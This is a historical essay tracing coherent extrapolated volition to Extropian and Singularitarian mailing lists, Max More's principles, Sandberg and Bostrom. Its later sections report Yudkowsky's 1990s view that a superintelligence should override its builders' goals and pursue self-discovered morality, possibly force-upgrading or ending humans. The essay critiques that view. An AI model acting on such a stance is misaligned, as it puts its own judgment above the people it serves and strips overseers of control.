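# Coherent extrapolated volition and its origins among the Extropians and Singularitarians

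## The communities and the 2004 proposal

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what the first AI far more intelligent than any human ought to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) advised its builders to have the AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and then act where those idealised wishes agreed. He advised against giving it a list of moral rules. Yudkowsky was 24, a self-taught theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that hoped to build such a machine itself. He had spent years on the mailing lists of two overlapping communities, the Extropians and the Singularitarians. Most of their members welcomed the idea of using technology to change the human body and mind, and looked forward to what people might become. It is hard to tell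 at first reading how much of that hope went into CEV, because Yudkowsky's stated aim was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

### The Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Transhumanists call such changes, including longer life and higher intelligence, enhancement. They use "posthuman" for a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. One route they often discussed was the upload, a human mind running on a computer instead of a brain. They also adopted the word "Singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear and the future becomes very hard to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word popular in 1993.

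The philosopher Max More built an organised following for these ideas around 1990 with his Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was a play on entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder, and More set out the movement's values in the Extropian Principles. The mailing list opened in 1991. Its regulars, many of them libertarians, argued about nanotechnology, freezing the dead for later revival, AI and politics. In a 1999 description of the list, Yudkowsky mentioned its "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" (anarcho-capitalists want markets without a state) and its sometimes heated debates about policy in the remote future.

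Several members later became well known. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post announcing a searchable copy of the archive, repeats a list of names that includes the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cryptographer Hal Finney. Lists like this one are based on later fame and don't show how active anyone was, but the archive confirms that some well-known people took part. Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, asked the list that February whether anyone offered a filtered version without the Area 51 enthusiasts.

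### The Singularitarians and SL4

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, announced a second mailing list, for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list its "original parent" and gave three reasons for starting a new one: the old list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He vetted applicants himself and, because the pool had more brains than money, would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who thought they might be interested. He set the launch for 11 April. The charter in the same message gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", evidently a slip, since 11 April 1999 was a Sunday and 11 March was a Thursday. The wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the site Timelines, repeats the March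 date.

The charter also barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle, and limited philosophy, ethics and morality to brief citations. Yudkowsky called such questions "entirely legitimate" but referred them to the older Extropian list. Members therefore started from the shared goal of hastening the Singularity and left arguments about that goal to the Extropians. Five years later, CEV was meant to answer a question the charter had excluded, that of what people should want from the future.

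On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two longer statements. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) set down what a Singularitarian was. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to carry out the work, and he posted it to both the Extropians and the Singularitarians.

A third list, SL4, followed in February 2000. It was named for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate how much of the future a person can face. People at the lowest level are comfortable with the technology of their own day, and those at the highest are comfortable with the Singularity and superhuman minds. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, a message to the Extropians that October, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that the scale measured what no longer shocked a person. Someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".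 He placed New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He conceded that almost everyone instead used the levels to describe what fascinated people.

Under the original definition, a person at level four could contemplate uploads calmly without wanting to become one, whereas in the looser usage a high level meant enthusiasm. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, drew on both senses when it recommended the scale to its readers. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the institute asked which level readers could face with "calm acceptance" and said it took no position on which was correct, but it also recommended careful wording as a way to move people up the scale.

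Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Its declared purpose, according to Timelines, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital, was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that stays beneficial to humans however intelligent it becomes. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published on 15 June 2001, was his first full treatment of the subject and described the design features and mental architecture that he thought would produce a benevolent machine. CEV later replaced the part of that theory about what the machine is for.

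The new organisations stayed close to the old one. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, thanked the Extropy Institute for letting SL4 hold its first online chat on the Institute's server. Around 2004 the two still shared a server. According to SL4's chat page from that time, they were not affiliated, but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in their chat rooms. This is good evidence of shared membership but weaker evidence of shared opinions, since the Extropians argued with each other constantly.

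### "Collective Volition"

By the spring of 2004 the Singularity Institute had an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. That May, its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), carried the description "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". Yudkowsky posted his new essay, "Collective Volition", on the SL4 wiki and dated its ideas to May 2004. In June he used a Foresight Institute notice, *Update to Friendly AI theory*, to tell a wider public where to find the essay. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the entire species was happy for him to go ahead. The name "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" came later, and Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) still used the old name that December.

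Yudkowsky explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a sense he wants B, and this is his volition. Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He asked for A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

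So far, Fred lacks only one piece of information and doesn't need to change as a person. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and must decide what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. To answer, he would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Some of today's Fred's wishes still apply directly. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

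Enhancement does come in here, but only inside a calculation. The AI would model a Fred who had learned and grown, and consult that model without changing the living Fred. Whether the result then leads to changes in him is a separate matter.

The 2004 formula extends this from one man to everybody. CEV is what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they converge and support each other, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as people wished. Yudkowsky called the programmers' starting procedure the "initial dynamic". He meant it to determine what arrangement humankind would want, not to govern permanently. It could then replace itself with that arrangement, even if that meant having no AI at all.

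Readers misunderstood this early on. Michael Roy Ames suggested on SL4 that collective volition was a set of data, which the AI would consult to learn what people want. In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied on 12 June that the AI should treat its own decision-making as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. He wanted to avoid a known failure, in which an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's preferences could succeed by altering people until their preferences were easy to satisfy. This was important to guard against in a proposal from a community that favoured altering people.

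### What survives as evidence

The history above rests mostly on dated list messages and essays that Yudkowsky published at the time, and this record has gaps. In June 1999, the Extropian Harvey Newstrom explained that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, reacted in capital letters and compared the loss to the burning of a library. The current public archive starts in 1996, and its original run holds about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people. For the first five years, the history has to rely on published statements such as the Extropian Principles instead of list messages.

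The copies have also changed a little since. The standard text of the 2004 essay carries the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Singularity Institute adopted only in January 2013, and it uses the later term for the proposal throughout. Yudkowsky's SL4 message of June 2004 now ends with a web address the Institute did not use until 2013. These look like routine updates, and there is no sign that anyone altered the arguments, but the exact wording of the first wiki version is uncertain.

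Memoirs are less reliable than the documents on details. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former list member remembers SL4 as splitting off from the Extropians so that people could discuss the most shocking ideas coherently. This broadly matches the documents, but it leaves out the 1999 Singularitarian list, and the writer admits being unsure who belonged to which group.

Yudkowsky wrote the 2004 essay alone, not as a manifesto agreed on by the Singularitarians, and warned in it that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The essay closes with ten questions, six of them credited to Samantha Atkins, Christian Rovner, Philip Sutton or someone who signed as XR7. Rovner, the Institute's volunteer coordinator, was still uneasy at the end of his exchange. Yudkowsky let anyone point out a problem for free, but subscribers who wanted to argue on SL4 about what sort of world CEV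 would produce had to donate to the Institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. As a result, the archive may contain less about the posthuman futures its members expected.

### Where a commitment to enhancement could sit

People can write proposals that don't reflect their own views on enhancement. With CEV, there are four places to look for such a difference.

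- The procedure itself, meaning the instructions the programmers start the AI with. If these told it to raise everybody's intelligence, it would do so whatever people wished.
- The choice of whose wishes count. Suppose only people who had paid to have their bodies frozen had a say. The outcome would lean towards very long lives, without a word about lifespan in the instructions.
- The author's examples and predictions. Yudkowsky remarks that the natural rule by which people age, weaken and die is the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. This is an opinion about death, and no step of the procedure depends on it.
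- The safeguards. One that Yudkowsky considers is a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

Only the procedure and the choice of whose wishes count can determine the result in advance. The AI would compute the same answer even if an example in the proposal were wrong or repelled half the readers. A Last Judge can stop an outcome but not replace it.

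The division is not absolute. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers about three attempts if the first extrapolation came out badly, and repeated attempts let them weakly steer the outcome. He calculated that choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits, and he thought that anyone who needed that many attempts had failed. Commitments in the procedure are also less final than they seem, since the initial dynamic can rewrite itself, although Yudkowsky expected built-in guesses to be harder to remove later than to add.

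An author's tastes can also influence which procedure he thinks of. Yudkowsky said that he began considering models based on volition when he read *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's 1997 novel, in which most of the characters are minds living as software. He told his readers to blame Egan for the next billion years. A procedure inspired by a novel about posthumans could still give a say to people who never want to become posthuman. To show that it favours enhancement, a critic would have to identify an instruction that does so, or people whose wishes it leaves out.

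## What Extropians believed about enhancement and choice

The Extropians' best-known document, the Extropian Principles, contains both their case for enhancement and their objection to forcing it on anyone. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More (2013) dated the first version to 1990, and he kept revising the text until 2003. The Principles were his own work. When More (1996) posted the January 1996 version of *The Extropian Principles* to the list that July, he said only that people calling themselves Extropians shared its attitudes "to various degrees". He did ask the list to criticise his later drafts, and in 1998 he thanked ten people by name, including Nick Bostrom.

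Under the Principles, people live better lives when they keep improving themselves through technology, but nobody may force anyone else. These two commitments can conflict. An AI that followed only the first would enhance everyone, whereas following only the second would mean leaving people as they are until they asked for something else.

### Enhancement as the better life

The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist non-profit, has republished text from the August 1992 version. Under the first principle, Boundless Expansion, More called for greater intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan and "infinite existence". By 1996 he had replaced personal power with effectiveness. The second principle, Self-Transformation, meant moral, intellectual and physical improvement, including changes to the body and brain. In 1996 he extended this to uploading, which he described as a move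 "into superior embodiments". He ended that version by looking forward to posthumans who would program themselves and might never die.

In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed the first principle Perpetual Progress and called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". When he sent the first draft to the list, he said that he also wanted to sound more sober (More 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0*). The main text no longer mentioned uploading, immortality or the Singularity, though the 1996 version had said that "some of us" expected the Singularity. Yudkowsky started his Singularitarian list the following April.

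More wrote that Extropians choose "challenge over comfort, innovation over emulation, transformation over torpor", and he called timidity and stagnation unworthy of them. On this view, a person who would rather stay an ordinary human has settled for less, and nobody ever finishes improving, because a probing mind "can always envisage a better self in the future".

Max More described a process in which molecules became organisms, organisms developed brains and human thought sped everything up, and he wanted people to continue the process and quicken it. This is a weak argument for enhancement, because the fact that a process has gone on for a long time is no reason to want it to continue. More did recognize that "evolution" is a value-neutral term. In August 1996 he agreed with a list member on this point and turned down "boundless evolution" as a name for the first principle. In 2013 he wrote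 that transhumanists do not regard human nature as having "any claim on our allegiance". If they are right, loyalty to human nature is no objection to enhancement, but a person who is content with human life still has no reason to give it up.

### Why nobody should be in charge

More's early case for free choice drew heavily on economics. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) took up the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of spontaneous order, an order that nobody designs, such as a language or a market. He proposed it as a limit on how transhumanists should pursue their goals.

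He argued that a central planner would need knowledge that is scattered among billions of people. Some would refuse to share it, and others couldn't, because skilled people often cannot put what they know into words. Even a planner who had all of it would fail to coordinate it, however great his computing power, and the facts would have changed before he finished. Prices avoid this problem by conveying what each person needs to know, so nobody has to understand the whole. More then applied the argument to enhancement. He held that a government would plan people's development into transhumans as badly as it plans industry, so individuals should experiment on themselves, under the single rule that they leave others to follow their own paths.

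A superintelligence that works out what humankind wants and acts on it looks much like this planner, but the argument applies to it only in part. An AI that could model people's minds would not need them to cooperate or to find the right words. More also made a point about computing power, which he illustrated with official statistics that governments keep having to correct. Those corrections are weak evidence about a machine far more intelligent than the people it studies. In 1998 he restated the claim, saying that no group of experts can understand and control a society of "other individuals like themselves", but a superintelligence would not be like the individuals in that society. That September, More conceded on the list that some centralised system might one day allocate resources better than markets. He doubted it, but said he would revise the Principles if it happened.

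His objection to coercion is stronger because it applies even to a planner who makes no mistakes. In 1996 he rejected coercion both for the "good of the whole" and for a person's own protection. He wrote that Extropians seek "neither to rule others nor to be ruled", and a planner who got every answer right would still be ruling people. He also gave a practical reason, that compulsion breeds ignorance by cutting the link between what people choose and what happens to them.

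### From spontaneous order to self-ownership

In August 1996, a list member named Hal raised the problem that governments may count as "spontaneous orders" if the term covers any order nobody planned. He recalled that the Principles of 1991 had used "Cooperative Diversity" instead. More replied that a spontaneous process can have results hostile to spontaneous order. He also doubted that the brutality and false beliefs behind powerful governments amounted to an ordering process, since he could not name the rules it followed.

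Eight days later, More gave up the principle of spontaneous order. He explained that few people without a background in theory understood it, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. He said he would replace it with self-ownership.

In September another member, James Daugherty, suggested the same replacement, apparently without knowing of More's decision. He noted that self-ownership was the basic principle of the libertarian Murray Rothbard and led logically to anarcho-capitalism, though he expected it to attract people who would not go that far. He criticised the old principle, Spontaneous Order, on the grounds that violence, coercion and slaving seemed "pretty spontaneous in human behaviour". A member called Hara Ra was sorry to lose Spontaneous Order, a favourite. More answered that self-ownership "subsumes" it. He listed free markets and spontaneous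 order under the heading of voluntary relationships, alongside personal responsibility, self-esteem, respect for others, rationality and self-direction.

The change was substantive, and it matters most for people who do not want to be enhanced. The argument from spontaneous order is that they should be left alone because many people trying different things will discover more than a planner could. That gives little reason to protect someone whose way of life teaches nobody anything. Under self-ownership, people have a claim to be left alone whether or not anyone else benefits.

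More did not carry out the plan as announced. Two years later his drafts of version 3.0 still contained Spontaneous Order alongside self-ownership. Dan Fabulich, who commented on them, objected that ownership is a political concept and that a person could doubt markets and still be an Extropian. More conceded the first point and considered "Personal Autonomy" as a name, but he insisted on keeping some explicit support for markets. On 21 October 1998 he announced that he had replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society. In the final text he also changed self-ownership to Self-Direction and referred readers to his essay on self-ownership for the full argument.

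The new principle tied the movement less closely to one economic system. In 1996 More had praised the free market at length and listed democracy among the things people were "evolving away from". In 1998 he wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of open society, though not under theocracies or authoritarian rule. The 2003 version, *The Principles of Extropy*, uses the heading "Open Society — Information and Democracy", according to a summary later reprinted by José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropy Institute. More also allowed strict communities within an open society as long as members were "free to leave", which is hard to ensure under any arrangement that covers the whole human race.

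In version 3.0 (1998), More wrote that Extropians decide for themselves in what ways "to change or to stay the same", a phrase the 1996 text lacked. His earlier complaints about coercion had mostly concerned officials who stopped people from experimenting on themselves, and in 1991 he had wanted to abolish the American drug regulator. The 1998 wording gave equal standing to people who want no change.

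The last version, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), extended this from "we" to "each individual", so it no longer described only how Extropians ran their own lives. It also narrowed the ban on coercion to "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". This sensibly lets parents stop small children from hurting themselves, but More did not say who judges whether a mind is mature and sound, so someone convinced enough of the case for enhancement could treat a person's refusal as proof that their mind is not mature or sound.

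| | 1996 (version 2.6) | 1998 (version 3.0) | 2003 (version 3.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan sought | "unlimited" | "indefinite" | "open-ended" |
| Principle for society | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |
| Principle for personal freedom | None of its own; covered under Self-Transformation | Self-Direction | Self-Direction |
| Who may choose to stay the same | Not mentioned | "We" | "Each individual" |
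| Coercion rejected | In general | In general | Of "mature, sound minds", except in self-protection |

### Gifts from superior forces

More kept one passage almost unchanged through all these revisions. By faith in a better future he meant trusting some outside power, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", to put things right for people. He thought such faith makes people passive, because they expect progress as a "gift bestowed on us by superior forces" in return for fixed belief and supplication. His own optimism meant getting to work. He said in the 1998 discussion that he did not mean a "sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism", a remark that Dan Fabulich quoted back to him.

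A superintelligence that abolishes disease and ageing for everyone fits More's description of a superior force rather well. The Sysop, a machine Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, does too. It would manage the matter of the solar system the way an operating system manages a computer.

The people who hope to build such a machine can reply that they are doing the work themselves. They treat the machine as a tool of human effort, as More asked, and he put artificial intelligence on his own list of technologies that would speed up the transformation. This is a fair defence of the builders, but they were a few dozen people at most, and everyone else would receive the results without having worked for them. More also differed from the builders on where superhuman intelligence would end up. He expected people to integrate intelligent technology "into ourselves in a posthuman synthesis", which would leave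 no separate power to wait for.

CEV addresses part of the complaint, because the AI would take its aims from people and could remove itself if they wanted it to. But it does not restore the link between effort and result that More cared about.

In his 2013 survey of the movement, More wrote that all transhumanists support personal choice in the use of enhancement. They continued to disagree about government, however. He thought some form of world government, perhaps controlled by a machine superintelligence, was likely to appeal only to the movement's liberal democrats. Some libertarians (Yudkowsky had once been one) also expected such a machine, but typically as a guide or local governor rather than an authority over the planet.

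### The right not to be modified

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist active on the Extropians list, gave the fullest defence of people who refuse enhancement. In *Morphological Freedom*, a talk he gave in Berlin in June 2001, he defined morphological freedom as the right to modify oneself according to one's desires (Sandberg, 2001). He derived it from more familiar rights. People have a right to live and to seek happiness, and since they disagree about what happiness is, they need the freedom to pursue it in their own ways. That freedom is worthless if others control their bodies, so people have a right to their own bodies. Together with freedom, this right gives them a right to change their bodies.

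Sandberg made this a negative right, one that obliges others not to interfere but doesn't oblige them to help. If he wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it. The right also means that nobody may "force us to change in a way we do not desire", and he held that no social circumstances could justify overriding it.

He called protection from coercive medicine possibly the most compelling argument for the idea. His example is an official in a country with public health care, at a time when doctors can cure many disabilities. The official sees disabled people as expensive and curing them all as a way to save money. Many disabled people would be glad to be cured, but others have built their lives and their sense of themselves around the disability, and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity.

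Sandberg thought that banning compulsory treatment would not sufficiently protect people who refused it, since an official could still denounce them as irresponsible and wasteful of public resources. He wanted law and public morality to recognise a right to have a different body, including protection from discrimination. Such protection goes beyond leaving people alone, and it is hard to derive from a purely negative right. An employer who prefers enhanced workers, for example, does not force anyone to change, so Sandberg needs some further principle to object. He only hints at one in his talk, when he asks for "a large dose of tolerance".

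Sandberg also had a political reason for joining the two halves of the right. Fear of new medical techniques tends to fade as they become familiar, and laws based on that fear lose support even where they guard against real abuse. A law that protects both those who want to change and those who don't would have the support of both groups. That depends on enthusiasts for enhancement standing up for people who refuse it, and Sandberg had seen some who did not. When a member of the Extropians list praised the idea of a "right to remain handicapped" that August, he replied that some self-professed transhumanists had made disabled people "rather angry" by not accepting it.

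Sandberg cited More's essay on self-ownership, and he closed one of the gaps in the Principles by stating explicitly that nobody may impose an enhancement. But he limited the talk to informed, consenting adults. He set aside the mentally ill, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as cases "where volition becomes problematic". CEV depends on a case close to the last of these, because the AI would work out what people would want if they had become different, although it would change only its models of them. Sandberg's right protects a living person's current desires, and he did not discuss what should happen if a wiser version of that person would desire something else.

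### Bostrom's argument from Lewis

Bostrom, by then a philosopher at Oxford, discussed wiser versions of ourselves in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which named the exploration of posthuman life as the core value of transhumanism. He used a theory published by the philosopher David Lewis in 1989 to answer the objection that this value asks humans to give up what they care about for the sake of some other kind of being. Lewis held that something is one of your values exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

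The phrase "want to want" distinguishes a craving from a desire that a person endorses. A smoker who wants a cigarette but would rather not want it does not value smoking in Lewis's sense.

1. What you value depends on what you would want to want under those ideal conditions, not on what you want today.
2. Humans are not perfectly acquainted with posthuman ways of living. They lack some of the necessary faculties, much as chimpanzees lack what it takes to understand human philosophy.
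3. Humans are not ideal deliberators either.
4. So there may be things that people do not want now, and do not even want to want, that would nevertheless pass Lewis's test.
5. Some forms of posthuman life may be among them.
6. If so, they are values for people already, because of dispositions people have today.

Bostrom concluded that exploring posthuman life need not mean abandoning human values, since some of our ideals may be beyond what our biology lets us reach. This answers the complaint if one accepts Lewis's theory, because Bostrom needs to show only that posthuman values and present human values could be the same.

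Lewis's definition does not by itself give anyone a reason to be enhanced. Someone who knew posthuman life perfectly might still reject it, or might want to go on wanting an ordinary human life. Under Lewis's test, neither a refuser's present reluctance nor an Extropian's enthusiasm settles whether that person has a reason to be enhanced.

Bostrom tried to bridge the gap earlier in the essay. He imagined Beethoven and Goethe still alive and healthy today. They might have become "rigid old grumps", but they might also have matured in ways we can hardly picture. Since we can't rule this out, he argued, there is a "serious possibility" of something very precious outside the human sphere, which gives us a reason to pursue the means to go there and find out.

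That is an argument for gathering information, and how strong it is depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that some posthuman way of life would pass Lewis's test for a given person, *G* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if the person changes and it does not, and *c* the cost of trying. Trying is worthwhile when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*.

A serious possibility of gain means that *p* is above zero, but it doesn't tell us how large *L* is. If *p* is one in ten, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss, even if trying has no other downside. For a drug that wears off by the evening, *L* is small and the argument is good. For an irreversible change to what a person cares about, *L* could be nearly everything the person now values. Bostrom recommended careful, incremental exploration, and said people could also learn from each other's experiences. But if volunteers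 can go first and report back, the argument gives everyone else a reason to wait.

By the end of the same section he had moved from "may" to "ought", calling technological enhancement a means "that we ought to pursue" in order to reach new values. Later in the essay he argued that, other things being equal, the technology should come as soon as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. Both claims assume that the chance is worth having. Someone who already shares the transhumanist goal will accept this, but the argument from Lewis does not establish it for anyone else.

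The test also has a problem, because perfect acquaintance with a posthuman's experiences may require a posthuman's senses and brain. The judge would then have become posthuman before giving a verdict, and people often approve of what they have become. Bostrom asked whether a posthuman could still be the same person as the human it came from, but he treated this as a limit on which changes a person could survive, not as a reason to doubt the verdict.

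Bostrom (2013) later defended stronger claims in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, arguing that some posthuman ways of being would be very good and that becoming posthuman "could be very good for us". He considered doubts based on personal identity, commitments to particular people or projects, and ways of life. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari (2019) attacked the most ambitious claim, that posthumanity would be better than present humanity. He took this to be the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman and found the argument for it fatally flawed, with Bostrom's writings as his main target. Bostrom's 2003 argument from Lewis is more modest, which makes it easier to defend but gives someone who refuses enhancement less reason to reconsider.

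Lewis's test resembles Yudkowsky's account of Fred and the diamond, since both depend on what a person would want with better knowledge, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. Bostrom cited Lewis and not Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky traced his interest in volition to Egan's novel. Bostrom also used the idea differently from Yudkowsky, and never proposed that anyone compute people's idealised wishes and act on them. He wrote that some people "prefer to stay the way they are" and that everyone should have the right to choose which enhancements, "if any", to use. He also thought that eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism gave good reason to be wary of collective decisions about modifying human beings.

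## From trusting a superintelligence to asking what humans want, 1996 to 2001

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent AI should find out what is right and do it, even if that meant the end of the human race. He did not think it should consult people's wishes, idealised or otherwise. He proposed CEV after giving up this position, but he kept more of the old argument than one might expect.

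### The interim meaning of life

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky told the Extropians about his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In the announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he described it as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

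A list member who signed as Twirlip asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure of himself, and why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer when, to Twirlip, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky answered that December with a theory of goals. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and dislikes the itch because evolution made itching unpleasant, which doesn't justify the dislike. A mind that questioned every goal would therefore start looking for one that justified itself, and this was what he meant by the Meaning of Life. He thought a "Power", a term he borrowed from Vinge's fiction for a vastly superhuman mind, would question its goals automatically. If what it found could override the goals its builders had given it, it would be ethical. He concluded that "the Powers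 will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

The argument has a gap near the start. A chain of justifications has to stop somewhere, but it can stop at an unjustified goal, as he thought the justifications for human goals do. He compared the Meaning of Life to a First Cause, but this comparison does not show that a Meaning of Life exists.

He gave a more careful version two years later, after another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked what chain of logic led him to seek the Singularity. The steps that Yudkowsky (1998) set out on 3 December were roughly these:

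1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either at least one goal has value or none has. If none has, every choice is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect any decision. One can therefore act as if something has value.
3. Nobody knows what that something is. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out, and it will try to act on what it finds.
4. So creating a superintelligence has positive value.

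He also assumed that moral questions have a single right answer, which does not depend on anyone's opinion and is probably "as strange and alien as quantum physics", and that nobody yet knew what it was.

Step 2 is a piece of expected-value reasoning. Let *q* be the chance that something has objective value, and let *D* be the difference that building a superintelligence would make to the amount of it. The expected difference is

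*qD* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *qD*.

This has the same sign as *D* for any *q* above zero, however small. On this reasoning, doubts about whether objective morality exists are no reason to hold back. The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on *D* being positive and on there being only two possibilities.

Dan Fabulich (1999), the Extropian who had commented on More's drafts, pointed out a third in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Goals might have real value for one agent and none for another. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, it might rate the result as good and he might rate it as bad, and both might be correct. If *s* is the chance that values are like this, and *E* is the difference the AI makes as measured by his own values, then his sum is *qD* + *sE*. The second term does not drop out, and it is large and negative for someone who ends up as spare parts.

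Yudkowsky replied the same day that he was not going to go over this again, mostly because the document Fabulich had read was out of date. He had since "decoupled" the AI's provisional goals from objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in any choice was the most correct, and Fabulich could add "to the AI" after "most correct" if he wished. This may save the AI's design, but it doesn't strengthen the case for building one, since an option that is most correct to the AI could be terrible for everybody else.

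A definition Yudkowsky had offered in January 1999 had a similar problem. Another member had complained that "objective morality" could not be defined without going in a circle, and he suggested "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. He expected all superintelligences to make the same choice, or at least all to rule out certain choices. Taken literally, though, the definition makes whatever a superintelligence does right by stipulation, so calling its choices right gives nobody a reason to feel reassured.

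Yudkowsky had a separate reason for wanting speed. He told Bostrom on 4 December 1998 that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humankind was to wipe itself out first. By September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he was asking the list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had been founded, who had paid for them and how they had found volunteers.

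### Whether anyone can foresee what posthumans will do

If a superintelligence is beyond human understanding, nobody can check in advance whether its choices will be good. The Extropians argued about this in September 1998. Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, and Vinge responded. They continued the discussion from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians list, where anyone could join in.

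In *Singularity* (Finney, 1998), Hal Finney responded to the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. He observed that insects cope with humans rather well. A butterfly knows nothing of human society but flies away from large animals, which is a successful prediction because some of them are trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. So people might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. The point is sound, but insects succeed by dodging or exploiting us, and they have no influence on what we want.

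Vinge had called the posthuman world "unknowable". But in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a statement that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

By 7 September, Vinge's replies had mostly satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson therefore turned to timing. In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that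 progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Yudkowsky wanted the debate to move on to specific models with assumptions people could challenge. Hanson was unpersuaded. He thought Yudkowsky's own analysis was so opaque, and its assumptions so unusual, that people spent their time trying to understand it instead of Vinge's.

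Yudkowsky thought only three questions about superintelligences mattered for the fate of humans: whether they need our atoms, whether they consider humans valuable, and whether they would "force-upgrade us".

| Need our atoms? | Value humans? | Force an upgrade? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | | We die |
| Yes | Yes | | We become superintelligences or stay human for ever, whichever is more efficient |
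| | Yes | Yes | We become superintelligences |
| | Yes | No | We live on as software "until we grow up" |
| No | No | | We probably get all the capacity we want, or they leave us alone |

He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and they changed every month. Only the third question concerns what the people themselves want. Even there, he assumed that anyone left alone would eventually grow up, so he included no case for people who keep refusing.

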